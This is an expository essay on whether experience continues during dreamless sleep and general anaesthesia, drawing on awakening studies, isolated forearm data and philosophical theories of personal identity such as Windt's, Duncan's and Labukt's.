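Windt's examples include a 1995 report by Clare Johnson of a lucid dream. Johnson felt that she was one of millions of greyish dots suspended in space. Then she seemed to become all of them, with no distinction between "I" and "them", until after "an indefinable length of time" she began to feel her body in bed. Windt interprets this as a change from a very simple dream to dreamless experience, but stresses that the report is only an anecdote.

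She also suggests, though she calls the idea "extremely speculative", that some white dreams are experiences of this kind. Someone who wakes with the impression of having experienced something, but can't say what, may have forgotten a dream, or there may have been nothing in the experience to describe. Michalak and colleagues asked people with white dreams whether they seemed to have forgotten something rich and detailed. On average, they said no in about 70% of cases. This fits Windt's suggestion, but it would also fit a faint image or thought that left little trace in memory.

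The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects that the idea of an empty "now" is unclear. He points out that people who report consciousness without content usually say they had no sense of time (Srinivasan 2020, *Consciousness Without Content*). Johnson described "timelessness" too. Windt replies, in effect, that the present can seem to stretch out indefinitely without any sense of one moment following another. But if feelings of duration and of timelessness both count as awareness of time, it is hard to see what report would be evidence against her account.

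Metzinger also asks how people could remember such a state, or how long it lasted, if they had no sense of self or time during it. The results on the sense of presence don't settle the dispute. A participant could answer yes because she had felt alive, felt time passing, or both, and only the sense of time would support Windt's account.

### Interviews about nothingness

For *Nothingness Is All There Is* (2022), Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues interviewed people who said they had recently been aware during sleep without being aware of any particular object, and who remembered it well. They shortlisted 38 such people from the 573 who answered an online survey about sleep, interviewed 18 of them, and analysed the reports of 12. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half on average, and the interviewers encouraged people to describe what they had felt rather than explain it.

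All twelve described a period of what the researchers called "nothingness", with no ordinary visual scene and often no feeling of having a body. For four people it began when a lucid dream dissolved. Five had stayed aware while falling asleep, and the other three suddenly found themselves in it, with no memory of what came just before.

On closer questioning, the experiences had some content. One person was aware of "tiny movements" and another of a light that seemed to be everywhere. A third felt a tapping but no self feeling it. Only two of the twelve said they had no sense of being located anywhere. By Windt's definition, many of these experiences may therefore have been very simple dreams rather than dreamless experiences.

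Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues did not record anyone's sleep, so they could not confirm that participants were asleep during the experiences they described. They also relied on memories of experiences from up to several weeks earlier. Many participants already knew about this kind of experience, which some meditation traditions value highly, so their expectations may have influenced what they reported or even experienced. One participant realised while in "the void" that this was the sort of experience they wanted to discuss in their upcoming interview.

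The study helps to show what people mean when they say they were aware of nothing. It doesn't show how common the experience is, because the researchers chose participants who said they had experienced it. Most people who wake with nothing to report may never have experienced anything like it.

### Did the experience happen before waking?

A sceptic could accept that all these people are sincere and still deny that they had the experiences while asleep. In 1937 researchers woke a sleeper from what is now called N3 by turning a doorknob, and the sleeper reported that "someone had made a noise like a train". The researchers thought the dream had happened in the minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the report, in which case the noise used to wake the sleeper had caused the dream.

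The sense of presence is especially open to this objection. The woman is awake when she hears the question, and she feels alive and aware of the present moment. She may mistake that feeling for a memory of how she felt before the alarm. White dreams could be false impressions too, just as people sometimes leave the house feeling that they have forgotten something when they haven't. An Advaita philosopher who says on waking that he remembers knowing nothing might be making a similar mistake.

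This can't fully explain the sense of presence, because the people who denied having felt it were also awake when they answered. But they may have woken more slowly or applied the definition more strictly.

Evidence from before the alarm would be stronger, and Michalak and colleagues analysed the EEG from the last two minutes of sleep. People with more fast activity in those minutes generally felt they had slept more lightly, but the link was weaker when they reported a dream or a white dream. So reports seem to be partly connected to brain activity before waking. This does not rule out the sceptical explanation, because the brain's sleeping state can persist for a while after waking and might affect what people imagine or infer then.

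Windt answers scepticism about dream reports by asking what grounds anyone has for thinking that they are just inferences or inventions. To conclude that a sleeper did not have the thoughts she reports, one would need to know that sleepers have no experiences, and Windt doesn't see how anyone could know this without trusting some reports. This is a good reply to someone who claims that all the reports are false, but it is less effective against someone who only doubts that they are all true.

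Stucky accepts that awakening studies have not conclusively shown how many blank reports reflect a lack of experience, whether every reported experience was real, or exactly when the experiences happened. Even if we accept all 432 descriptions of content in the study by Michalak and colleagues, the share of awakenings that followed unconsciousness could be anywhere from 0% to 58%. It would be 0% if every other awakening interrupted an experience that the sleeper then forgot. It would be 58% if all the white dreams and feelings of presence were false impressions and the remaining sleepers had experienced nothing. The estimate of 11% assumes that every sleeper's report was correct.

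Researchers could avoid some of these problems if sleepers reported their experiences without waking up. Lucid dreamers can already do this with eye movements, and Stucky suggests that sleepers might also communicate this way during dreamless awareness. But a sleeper who remembers an instruction and decides to move her eyes is thinking about at least that, so her signal could not show that she was experiencing only the passing of time.

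## Is general anaesthesia a gap in experience or a gap in memory?

Suppose a surgeon removes the woman's molar under general anaesthesia. She remembers the anaesthetist injecting something into her hand, then a nurse telling her that it is over, but nothing of the hour in between. She may have experienced nothing during that hour, or she may have dreamed, or felt the surgeon rocking the tooth, and forgotten. Anaesthetics like propofol prevent memories at lower doses than they need to cause unconsciousness. Nobody could have woken her halfway through the operation to ask what she was experiencing.

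### What an anaesthetic takes away

An anaesthetised patient may be unable to respond, unaware of her surroundings, without any experience, or unable to form memories. These effects often occur together, but an anaesthetist can produce some without the others. Muscle relaxants, which surgeons often need, paralyse a patient without making her unconscious. If too little anaesthetic reaches a paralysed patient's brain, she may be awake and in pain while looking fully anaesthetised.

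Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, distinguish three states a patient may be in: connected consciousness, which is experience of one's surroundings; disconnected consciousness, which is experience cut off from them, as in a dream; and unconsciousness, which is the absence of experience.

| State | Any experience? | Aware of surroundings? | Can obey a command? | Can recall it later? |
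|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | No | No | No | No |
| Disconnected | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Connected | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless paralysed | Possibly, but probably rarely |

Only the first state is a gap in experience. A patient who remembers nothing could have been in any of the three.

The anaesthetic etomidate normally sedates mice and impairs their memory. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, the drug sedates mice that lack one component of a brain receptor just as much, but does not impair their memory. Etomidate therefore seems to cause amnesia partly through receptors that are not needed for sedation.

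### Squeeze my hand

The isolated forearm technique lets a paralysed patient answer questions during an operation. Michael Tunstall introduced it in the 1970s to find out whether women were awake during caesarean sections. It works as follows:

1. The anaesthetist gives the patient the anaesthetic.
2. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm until no blood can reach the forearm.
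3. The muscle relaxant then paralyses the rest of the body but not that forearm. Once little of the drug is left in the blood, the anaesthetist can release the cuff.
4. Someone asks the patient to squeeze their hand. If she does, they may ask her to squeeze twice if she is in pain.

Researchers count a movement as a response if it follows the command, or if the patient is clearly trying to communicate. They ignore reflexes and random twitches. A patient who does not respond may still be having experiences. She may be dreaming and so not hear the command, or her arm may be too weak to move.

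Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies of adults. Of 1,131 patients, 393 (34.8%) responded between the start of anaesthesia and the end of surgery. In the studies that covered the whole operation, 208 of 666 patients (31.2%) responded more than ten minutes after the start, although this figure includes responses whose exact timing was unclear. Of the 485 patients asked what they remembered, 30 (6.2%) recalled the surgery.

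These figures probably overstate how often patients are conscious in ordinary operations. Most of the studies were small, only seven were randomised trials, and eight were of caesarean sections. Two anaesthetists who did not know the results judged that 16 of the 34 combinations of drugs and doses were too light. In one study, 23 of 32 patients given midazolam and alfentanil responded during surgery. The investigator called this "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

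Light anaesthesia does not obviously explain all the responses, however. The results for each study add up to 141 responses among 325 patients on the light combinations (43%) and 252 among 806 on the others (31%). Without one large study in which few patients responded, the second figure would be 44%. But some of the doses that the anaesthetists judged adequate were also low. In one study, patients typically received isoflurane at 0.3 MAC. (One MAC, or minimum alveolar concentration, is the concentration of an inhaled anaesthetic at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin.)

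Robert Sanders and colleagues reported the large study in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). They tested 260 patients in routine practice, just after an anaesthetist had put a breathing tube down the windpipe, which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Bonhomme and colleagues note that the true rate may be higher, because Sanders's team did not count unclear responses or test patients later in the operation.

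The patients who responded to commands were younger on average than those who did not, so Richard Lennertz and colleagues tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40. *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (University of Sydney, 2022) reports that 11 per cent responded, and about half of those signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly recalled the surgery. Patients responded less often if they received anaesthetic continuously until the breathing tube was in, which suggests that a single starting dose sometimes wears off too soon.

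Lennertz's team also spoke nonsense to the patients as a check. Thirteen patients moved only after the command and four moved only after the nonsense, so a few of the responses may have been coincidences.

Across these two studies, 49 patients responded, and there is no report that any of them remembered the command. If 6% of such experiences left a memory, the chance that all 49 patients would forget would be about 1 in 20. A patient's lack of memories is therefore almost no evidence that she was unconscious in the minutes after intubation.

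Far fewer patients later recall being aware during surgery, between 0.1% and 0.4% in the largest studies covered by *Dreaming during anaesthesia*. According to the anaesthetist Peter Odor, about 1 patient in 19,600 reports awareness without being asked, compared with 1 or 2 in 1,000 when interviewers ask directly.

### Does the test itself wake people?

A patient under general anaesthesia who squeezes once when told to, and twice to say that she is in pain, seems to have understood what was said to her and reported how she feels. It is hard to see how she could do this without experiencing anything. But this result may not apply to patients who are not paralysed.

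Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients in forearm studies rarely move to show that they are awake until someone gives them a command. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but Pandit knows of no report of one obeying a command. Researchers in two trials failed to get a response from 300 such patients, at doses similar to those in many forearm studies.

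Pandit suggests that paralysis rouses the brain. When lower parts of the brain send a signal to the muscles, they also send a copy to the cortex, which compares it with what the muscles do. If the muscles do not move, the mismatch activates the cortex. The mismatch would be smaller in a patient with one free forearm than in someone completely paralysed, but larger than in someone given no muscle relaxant. If this is right, the muscle relaxant may cause some of the consciousness that the forearm test detects.

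A large British audit of accidental awareness fits this theory. Patients reported awareness after about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with muscle relaxants, but only 1 in 136,000 without them. A simpler explanation, though, is that anaesthetists can give more anaesthetic when they see a patient start to move. A paralysed patient can't move, so she may go on receiving too little.

Pandit also writes that patients do not respond to commands at about 1 MAC or above. This is good evidence that deeply anaesthetised patients are not aware of the operating theatre, but they could still be dreaming.

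### Dreams under anaesthesia

*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Pilleriin Sikka, Sherry Hu and Boris Heifets, June 2026) covers 157 studies with 87,866 participants. Typically 3–8% of patients in large clinical trials recalled a dream, compared with often 40–80% of healthy volunteers in experiments. A study in Oman found a typical clinical result, with 7.6% of 300 patients recalling dreams (Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa, *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, 2024).

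One reason for the difference is timing. Experimenters usually question volunteers as soon as they wake, and sometimes wake them several times. In nearly a quarter of the clinical studies of adults, the interviews took place more than 24 hours after the anaesthetic. In two clinical studies that compared interview times, patients recalled more dreams when asked immediately after the breathing tube was removed than when asked in the recovery room.

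Researchers also differ in what they ask. Only 13 of the 141 clinical studies defined dreaming, compared with 12 of the 16 experimental ones. If a patient's dream includes sounds from the operating theatre, some researchers count it as dreaming and others as possible awareness.

Forgetting may not fully explain why volunteers report dreams more often than surgical patients, because volunteers are often less deeply anaesthetised. In one experiment with the sedative dexmedetomidine, volunteers recalled dreams in up to 92.5% of cases, but 22.6% of participants had also been aware of their surroundings. So we can't assume from such experiments that surgical patients dream as often and forget.

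Dream reports also vary with the drug. Every clinical study of adults in which at least 65% of patients recalled dreams used ketamine or a related drug. People given ketamine often describe floating, leaving their bodies or seeing intense colours, whereas those given other anaesthetics more often dream about family, work or holidays.

The timing of the remembered dreams is also unclear. If patients dreamed throughout surgery and remembered a fair share of their dreams, those who were under for longer should report more dreams. But 11 of the 12 studies that looked for a link between dream recall and the length of the anaesthetic found none. Many of the dreams may therefore come from the last few minutes, when the drugs are wearing off. Or patients may dream for much longer and remember only the end. When the woman wakes from her tooth extraction and describes a beach, she has probably had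 an experience since the injection, but it may have lasted only a minute.

### Waking volunteers from propofol

As with sleepers, researchers can reduce the effects of forgetting by questioning sedated volunteers as soon as they wake. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that, when interviewed, 4 of 11 volunteers who had become unresponsive on propofol described dreams or similar experiences, as did 5 of 11 on the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane and 15 of 18 on dexmedetomidine. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, most of the volunteers who had been unresponsive on propofol or dexmedetomidine also described inner experiences.

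Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, gave propofol to 20 healthy volunteers and tried to wake each one a maximum of three times. The volunteers counted aloud as the dose rose, until they stopped and fell asleep. The researchers then adjusted the dose until they could rouse a volunteer only by calling loudly and squeezing the muscle between the neck and shoulder. They made 52 attempts, and each time asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?"

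In answer to the first question, volunteers gave 12 vivid reports, such as having been part of a wolf pack, and 9 vague ones. They reported two white dreams, and once they said they had experienced nothing. The other 28 attempts produced no usable answer. From the answers to both questions, the researchers counted 24 reports of experience, 5 of no experience and 23 uninformative ones.

Volunteers therefore described an experience in 24 of the 29 usable reports (83%). If the 23 uninformative cases are included, the true figure could be anywhere from 24 of 52 (46%), if none of them followed an experience, to 47 of 52 (90%), if all of them did.

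Propofol can make people talkative, so some volunteers may have invented the experiences they reported. To check, the researchers asked which country various real and made-up cities were in, and the volunteers rarely fabricated an answer. The volunteers could also repeat a list of five words. This suggests their short-term memory was working by the time of the interview, but doesn't show whether it worked while they were sedated.

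The researchers also tested whether two measures of the complexity of brain activity could show who had been having an experience. For the first, they sent magnetic pulses into the brain and used an EEG to measure how varied the response was. The second, Lempel-Ziv complexity, measures how many different patterns there are in the brain's spontaneous activity, so a repetitive signal gets a low score.

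Under sedation, the average score for the response to the pulses fell from 53.6 to 22.1, and Lempel-Ziv complexity fell from 0.309 with eyes closed to 0.274. But neither score differed significantly between awakenings with and without reports of experience. The response to the pulses was on average slightly more complex before reports of no experience (27.3) than before reports of experience (21.7), the opposite of what we would expect if complexity tracked experience.

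With only five reports of no experience, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The magnetic recordings also took several minutes and ended a minute before each awakening, so they may not have coincided with the dreams. The researchers calculated Lempel-Ziv complexity from the final minute, so timing is less of a problem for that measure. A low score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that someone is experiencing nothing.

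The volunteers were deeply sedated, but a firm squeeze could still rouse many of them, and nobody was operating on them. Their reports show that people can have experiences under propofol when they look unconscious, but not that experience continues at doses high enough to keep a patient from rousing at a surgical incision. The forearm results from the minutes after intubation are similarly limited, because stimulation was strong then and some patients had received only one dose of anaesthetic.

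### Learning without remembering

Some patients learn things during anaesthesia without being able to recall them. For example, a recording might play the word "lemon" during surgery. If patients who heard it later complete "le-" as "lemon" more often than people who didn't, at least some of them have an implicit memory of the word.

In *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021) reviewed 61 studies with 3,906 patients in 119 groups and found evidence of implicit memory in 43 of the groups (36%). A group could show an effect even if only some of its members had learned something, so this doesn't mean that 36% of the patients had.

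Implicit memory appeared in 42 of the 103 groups under general anaesthesia but in only 1 of the 16 under deep sedation. Nearly all the groups under general anaesthesia received muscle relaxants, which Linassi, Obert and colleagues suggest can allow anaesthetists to use less anaesthetic. This could explain why implicit memory was more common under general anaesthesia, which might be expected to block learning more effectively.

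These results show that some sounds affected the patients' brains, but not that the patients experienced them. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* makes the same distinction. Bonhomme and colleagues think even unconscious patients may form implicit memories. If the woman completes "le–" as "lemon" after her operation, she may have heard the word and forgotten it, or her brain may have processed it without her experiencing it.

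### Can experience stop altogether?

Anaesthetics can erase memories, so the best evidence that they can also stop experience comes from brain recordings. In an experiment described in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine and propofol and compared the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. The ratio of fast to slow activity in several parts of the cortex was lower before reports of no experience than before reports of dreams. This suggests that some reports of no experience were accurate, although, as in sleep, the difference might instead reflect whether volunteers remembered their dreams.

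According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026), propofol and most inhaled anaesthetics increasingly slow the brain's activity as the dose rises. Ketamine leaves the cortex active, and its responses to magnetic pulses remain almost as complex as when a person is awake. In one experiment that Sikka and her colleagues include, all the volunteers reported dreams after ketamine, while none did after propofol or xenon. Either propofol and xenon stopped experience in these volunteers, or they blocked memory much more effectively than ketamine did. Bajwa and colleagues' results show that propofol does not always stop experience, so the dose probably matters as well.

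At high enough doses, propofol and similar drugs cause burst suppression, in which bursts of activity in the EEG alternate with flat periods. All the proposed signs of experience, such as fast activity at the back of the brain, require an active cortex. Anyone who thinks experience depends on cortical activity therefore has good reason to believe that experience stops during the flat periods. It might return with each burst, so a patient could have many short gaps in experience instead of one long one.

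Someone would need to look at the EEG itself, because the simplified scores on anaesthetic monitors can mislead. One common score is the bispectral index, which anaesthetists usually aim to keep between 40 and 60 during surgery. When researchers gave muscle relaxants to awake volunteers who had received no anaesthetic, the index fell as low as 44. Linassi and Zanatta's team cite this as evidence that a patient can be awake while the index is in the range used for surgery. Burst suppression occurs under deeper anaesthesia than most operations require, so the woman may never have reached it during her tooth extraction.

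A longer gap is most likely when surgeons cool a patient's body and stop the circulation, as they do in some heart operations. If the brain becomes cold enough, its electrical activity can stop. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025) reports a small study of such operations and concludes that signs of implicit learning, and brain activity associated with consciousness, may be present even then. But implicit learning does not require experience. If the brain activity was real, those patients' brains were still active, so the finding would not show whether an electrically inactive brain can experience anything. Electrodes on the scalp can miss faint or deep activity, so a flat EEG does not prove that experience has stopped. But when a recording stays flat for many minutes, there is little reason to think that the patient is still having experiences, unless one already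 believes, as Descartes did, that the mind never stops thinking.

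## If experience stops, what makes the person who wakes the same person?

Suppose the anaesthetic did stop the woman's experience while the surgeon took out her molar. Nearly everyone would agree that the woman who opens her eyes afterwards is the one who felt the needle go into her hand, but philosophers disagree about what makes her the same person. Two of the main theories can easily explain how she survives the gap, because they don't make survival depend on experience. A third theory does, which makes her survival much harder to explain.

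### Memories, plans and a living body

According to psychological theories, a person lasts as long as enough of her memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits carry over from one time to the next, in overlapping chains of cause and effect. People have these standing states even when they aren't using them. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, points out that someone's memory of a tenth birthday party doesn't go away when he thinks about something else or falls asleep. While the surgeon was working, the woman still knew her husband's name and still intended to go back to work on Thursday.

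On the biological view, the woman is a living human animal, and the animal was on the table throughout, with its heart beating. The best-known version is animalism, which Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon defend. Animalists accept that she is also a person, but they think she could stop being a person and still exist, just as someone can stop being a nurse or a New Yorker and still exist.

Severe dementia is a problem for the psychological theory. Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, notes that it destroys almost all of a patient's episodic memory and her ability to carry out long-term plans, and can greatly change her character. If the theory is right, a woman could never become a patient in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease, because that patient would be somebody else. She would then have no direct selfish reason to make sure that the patient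 got good care, but most people who worry about dementia think they do have such a reason.

The biological view has awkward cases too. In *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, Duncan (2019) asks readers to think that 2 + 2 = 4. They are to imagine that, during the thought, aliens painlessly destroy all of their body except the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and keep it working normally. Duncan takes it as certain that whoever began the thought also finished it. But a cerebrum is not an animal, so the biological view implies that the original thinker no longer exists. Some supporters of the view, such as Peter van Inwagen, hold that a detached cerebrum can itself be an organism, which would avoid the problem.

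Cleeveley (2024) tries to keep both theories by arguing that "I" can mean either a person in Locke's sense or a human animal, which are two thinkers in the same place. "Will I wake up?" then has two meanings, although the answer to both is yes after a routine tooth extraction.

### Going where the stream goes

The third theory, the phenomenal approach, starts from the idea that a person survives if her conscious life goes on. Suppose the woman puts a piece of chocolate in her mouth, closes her eyes and tastes it for ten seconds without a break. Labukt finds it difficult to see how she could have ceased to exist, even if aliens replaced all her memories or her whole body during those ten seconds. If she knew that someone was going to torture whoever finished the chocolate, she would have reason to be afraid.

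In a 2005 paper, Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne imagine the opposite case, in which a person permanently loses the capacity for experience but behaves exactly as before, becoming what philosophers call a zombie. Dainton and Bayne suspect that many people would respond to this prospect much as they would to imminent death. The living animal would survive, and so would whatever stores its memories and plans. If becoming a zombie nonetheless ends a person's existence, neither of the first two theories can be right.

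Dainton and Bayne also reinterpret a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. You learn that your captors will torture you tomorrow, but that a machine will first replace your memories and beliefs with someone else's. Most people would still dread the pain, as well as the brainwashing. Williams took this to support a bodily theory of identity. But your stream of consciousness also stays with your body in this case, so you may fear the pain because it will occur in that stream.

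Dainton and Bayne imagined a "stream diverter", which moves a stream of consciousness from one brain to another, to separate the stream from the person's psychology. If your stream and your psychology both moved to Smith's brain, they think you would go with them and leave your body behind. They also think that if only your psychology moved, you would stay where you were. Someone who doubts that a stream could leave the brain that produces it won't learn much from the first case, but that doubt doesn't affect the second, in which the stream stays in its original brain.

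Duncan tries to do without such machines. He extends his claim about the brief thought from each moment to the next, and concludes that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. If the stream could continue without some condition, such as keeping the same body, then a person could survive without it too, so that condition isn't necessary for survival. Only the stream itself and whatever it requires could be necessary.

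That leaves theories on which a person can survive in either of two ways. Duncan thinks these tend to lead to contradictions. Suppose a person survives if he keeps either his brain or his right arm, and surgeons attach Peter's right arm to Quinton. The man with Peter's brain is then Peter, and so is Quinton, although they are two men. A defender could remove the contradiction by ranking the conditions, so that the arm counts only if the brain no longer exists, but it is hard to see any other reason for this rule.

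### The bridge problem

If a person lasts only as long as her stream of consciousness, the woman did not survive her operation. The bridge problem is to explain what joins the streams before and after a gap. It may arise in waking life too. Erdenk (2015), in *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted*, mentions epileptic absence seizures, in which patients lose the flow of experience for a few seconds.

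Johan Gustafsson proposed a solution in his 2011 paper "Phenomenal Continuity and the Bridge Problem". He thinks the last experience before a gap can be connected to the first one after it in the way Dainton thinks successive notes are connected, as if the gap had never happened. For the woman, the sting of the needle would lead directly into the sound of the nurse's voice. According to Erdenk, Gustafsson's rule connects each experience to the nearest one in time that the same brain produced.

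Erdenk objects that the brain is then what makes her the same person, so the theory is really a bodily one. This isn't quite fair to Gustafsson, because the brain might explain why the two experiences are connected while the connection itself keeps her in existence. But he then needs evidence that experiences do connect across gaps, and Labukt points out that he relies on very few introspective reports.

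Reports that the stream has started afresh would not refute Gustafsson either, because the person may have forgotten her last experience before the gap, or may be too confused on waking to notice that it lingers. Anaesthesia makes his proposal harder to believe, though, because the drugs can block memories of the last moments before the gap. If the woman has no memory of the needle, it is unclear how its sting could still be part of what she experiences when the nurse speaks.

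Labukt has a further objection, which would apply even if experiences always connected in practice. The view implies that if just one experience failed to connect with the next one the same brain produced, a new person would come into existence. Labukt finds that very hard to believe.

### A capacity that lasts through the night

Most supporters of the phenomenal approach therefore turn to the capacity for consciousness, which does not stop when experience stops. A sleeping woman has this capacity because an alarm clock would wake her. Duncan's definition is that she has it at a given time if, with her parts arranged as they are then, she is conscious or would be with appropriate stimulation.

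The word "appropriately" keeps the definition from covering too much. As Labukt observes, someone could presumably rearrange a desk's atoms until they produced experience, but the desk does not have a capacity for consciousness now. Duncan counts vigorous shaking, cold water and cardiopulmonary resuscitation as appropriate. He excludes anything that adds or removes parts directly responsible for consciousness, or that rearranges them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes.

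Shaking will not wake an anaesthetised patient, but Labukt accepts that the patient's capacity for consciousness is intact, because she can wake up without anyone rebuilding part of her brain.

The capacity also has to be the same one before and after the operation. Dainton explains this in terms of the experiences it would have produced. In definitions quoted by Erdenk, he calls anything that can directly produce experience an "experience producer". Two producers are linked at a given time if the person has their experiences together, or would if both were active. Producers can also be linked across time. The woman's brain produced no experience at 9.10 or a moment later, but if it had been active at both times, she would have felt the first experience lead into the second. A chain of such links runs from the needle to the nurse's voice. Dainton identifies the self with the system these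 links hold together, so on his view she existed throughout the operation.

Dainton develops this into a full theory in *The Phenomenal Self*. But van Inwagen questions theories of this kind in general, arguing that we can't find out whether a situation contains one continuous consciousness without first finding out whether it contains one continuous thinker. If he is right, consciousness can't explain what makes the thinker the same.

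Duncan answers by describing the capacity's physical parts without mentioning whose they are. He suggests that capacities at neighbouring moments are the same only if the parts and arrangements they share could support consciousness by themselves. Suppose the woman's capacity depends on 100 parts, any 60 of which would be enough for consciousness. If a surgeon replaces 10, the remaining 90 could still produce consciousness, so she keeps the same capacity. If the surgeon replaces 50 at once, the remaining 50 are too few, so the result is a new capacity. But if the surgeon replaced all 100 in ten steps of 10, the woman would still have her original capacity, because 90 parts carry over at each step.

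Duncan does not claim to know which parts these are. He thinks the evidence leaves open whether consciousness needs the whole brain, the cerebrum or a smaller region, and even whether silicon chips could replace that tissue.

### Four tonsillectomies

Labukt tests these theories with four imaginary operations. In each, a patient has his tonsils out and has no experience under the anaesthetic. Something goes wrong in the parts of his brain directly responsible for consciousness. A person then wakes exactly when the patient would have woken anyway, with a brain made of the same matter in the same arrangement.

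In the first operation, the surgeon accidentally gives the patient a second drug, which makes small but important changes to the structure of the parts of his brain that produce consciousness. Even if the anaesthetic wore off, his brain could not produce consciousness. His brain then releases a chemical that completely reverses the changes. On Duncan's view, the patient died because he temporarily lost his intact capacity for consciousness, and a new person woke up in his place. Labukt doesn't think anyone could reasonably accuse the surgeon of killing the patient.

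People's attitudes to comas also count against Duncan's view. Some comas probably involve damage that temporarily leaves the brain unable to produce consciousness, even when stimulated. When such a patient recovers, his family don't doubt that he is the same person, and learning which part of his brain had stopped working would not change their minds.

Dainton and Bayne found it "highly implausible" that a patient would die in a case like this. They suggested that a second-order capacity for consciousness is enough for survival. Something has this capacity if it can't produce consciousness now but will regain the ability by itself under normal conditions. The patient's brain was going to repair itself, so on this view he survived.

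In the second operation, the patient's brain can't repair the damage, so the surgeon quickly injects a chemical that reverses it. This patient lost the second-order capacity too, so he died on Dainton and Bayne's proposal as well as on Duncan's. But two patients in neighbouring operating theatres could have exactly the same damage, with one brain releasing the chemical itself and a surgeon injecting it into the other. It is hard to believe that the first patient lived and the second died because of where the chemical came from.

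Dainton later offered a more permissive option, on which a "defective" capacity for experience is enough for a person to survive. A person's capacity is defective if he can't have experiences now but could after fairly minor alterations, whoever makes them. The second patient survives on this version.

In the third operation, the surgeon forgets where the tonsils are and points a laser at the patient's brain. By the time she notices, the brain is only a little closer to being able to produce consciousness than his liver is. A machine that has scanned his brain then puts it back together atom for atom. Rebuilding a brain is not a minor alteration, so the patient had lost even the defective capacity and, on all three versions, had died.

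In the fourth case, the surgeon decides that a demon is living in the patient's brain, removes the parts that produce consciousness and dissolves them in acid. No capacity of any kind exists until the machine rebuilds those parts perfectly from the same particles.

| Operation | What was left of the capacity | If it must stay intact | If the power to repair itself is enough | If a defective capacity is enough |
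|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Damaged, but able to repair itself | Died | Survived | Survived |
| Second | Damaged, but easy for someone else to repair | Died | Died | Survived |
| Third | Almost nothing | Died | Died | Died |
| Fourth | Nothing | Died | Died | Died |

Labukt thinks that the patient would exist after all four operations, but is less sure about the last two and accepts that others may disagree. The first two cases are strong evidence against the stricter versions of the theory, because the damage is slight and similar things may happen in real comas. The last two are weaker evidence, because they depend on a machine that nobody has built and people's reactions to them vary. But they reveal another difficulty, because damage comes in degrees and there seems to be no principled point at which a capacity becomes too defective for a person to survive. Dainton admits that his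 generous version would have many borderline cases, and counts this against it.

Duncan anticipates the objection with the case of Aurora, a woman who loses the capacity for consciousness through a brain injury and regains it when her brain heals. He accepts that on his theory the person who wakes is not Aurora, though he grants that this may seem wrong. Readers who can't accept it could count the capacity after a gap as the same one if it has the right causal links to the earlier capacity or shares enough parts with it. Aurora would then stop existing and later exist again. Duncan leaves the details to people who think this can happen.

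### Ten seconds of replacement

The tonsillectomy cases suggest that an unbroken capacity isn't necessary for survival. Labukt also doubts that it is sufficient. Suppose aliens anaesthetise the woman and Barack Obama. They destroy all of her body except the neurons that give her the capacity for consciousness, and put these into Obama's brain in place of his own. A few hours later someone wakes up and remembers being re-elected president. According to the capacity theory, this person is the woman who came in to have a tooth out.

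Labukt thinks more people would doubt that the woman survives under anaesthetic than would doubt it if she had stayed conscious, with one unbroken stream of experience leading to the memory of the election. But a general anaesthetic can hardly make the difference between life and death here. A supporter of the phenomenal approach can say the conscious version shows that she survives in both. The philosopher Peter Unger drew the opposite conclusion from similar cases. He thought experience distracts people, and that they should trust their judgement about the unconscious versions.

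A second set of cases concerns replacing the neurons that produce consciousness.

- In the first, aliens anaesthetise the woman and replace these neurons with perfect copies, one at a time, over ten seconds. She wakes two hours later.
- In the second, they anaesthetise her, destroy all the neurons at once and put in a perfect copy ten seconds later.
- In the third, they replace the neurons one at a time over ten seconds while she is awake and tasting chocolate. The taste never changes.

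On Dainton's and Duncan's theories, she survives the first and third procedures but not the second. Labukt finds the first disturbingly like the second. In both, someone with entirely new neurons wakes after two hours, and the brief connection between new and old neurons in the first seems a weak basis for survival. The third feels different, because it is very tempting to think that the woman would go where the taste of the chocolate goes.

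On Jeff McMahan's version of the phenomenal approach, a person can survive complete replacement only if it happens much more slowly. This gives the more natural answer about the first procedure, but implies that the woman is gone before she finishes the chocolate. Someone could accept both reactions by saying that rapid replacement kills only people who are unconscious, but then she could die by falling asleep halfway through.

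So supporters of the phenomenal approach have to reject one of the reactions. The reaction about the chocolate would be easier to give up if it came only from how the experience feels to the person at the end. Whoever finished the chocolate would feel that she had tasted it from the start, whether or not she had existed that long. But Duncan would say she could not be wrong about this, at least over the length of a short thought. Readers who accept his argument have more than an intuition to support the third case, and they must reject McMahan's restriction.

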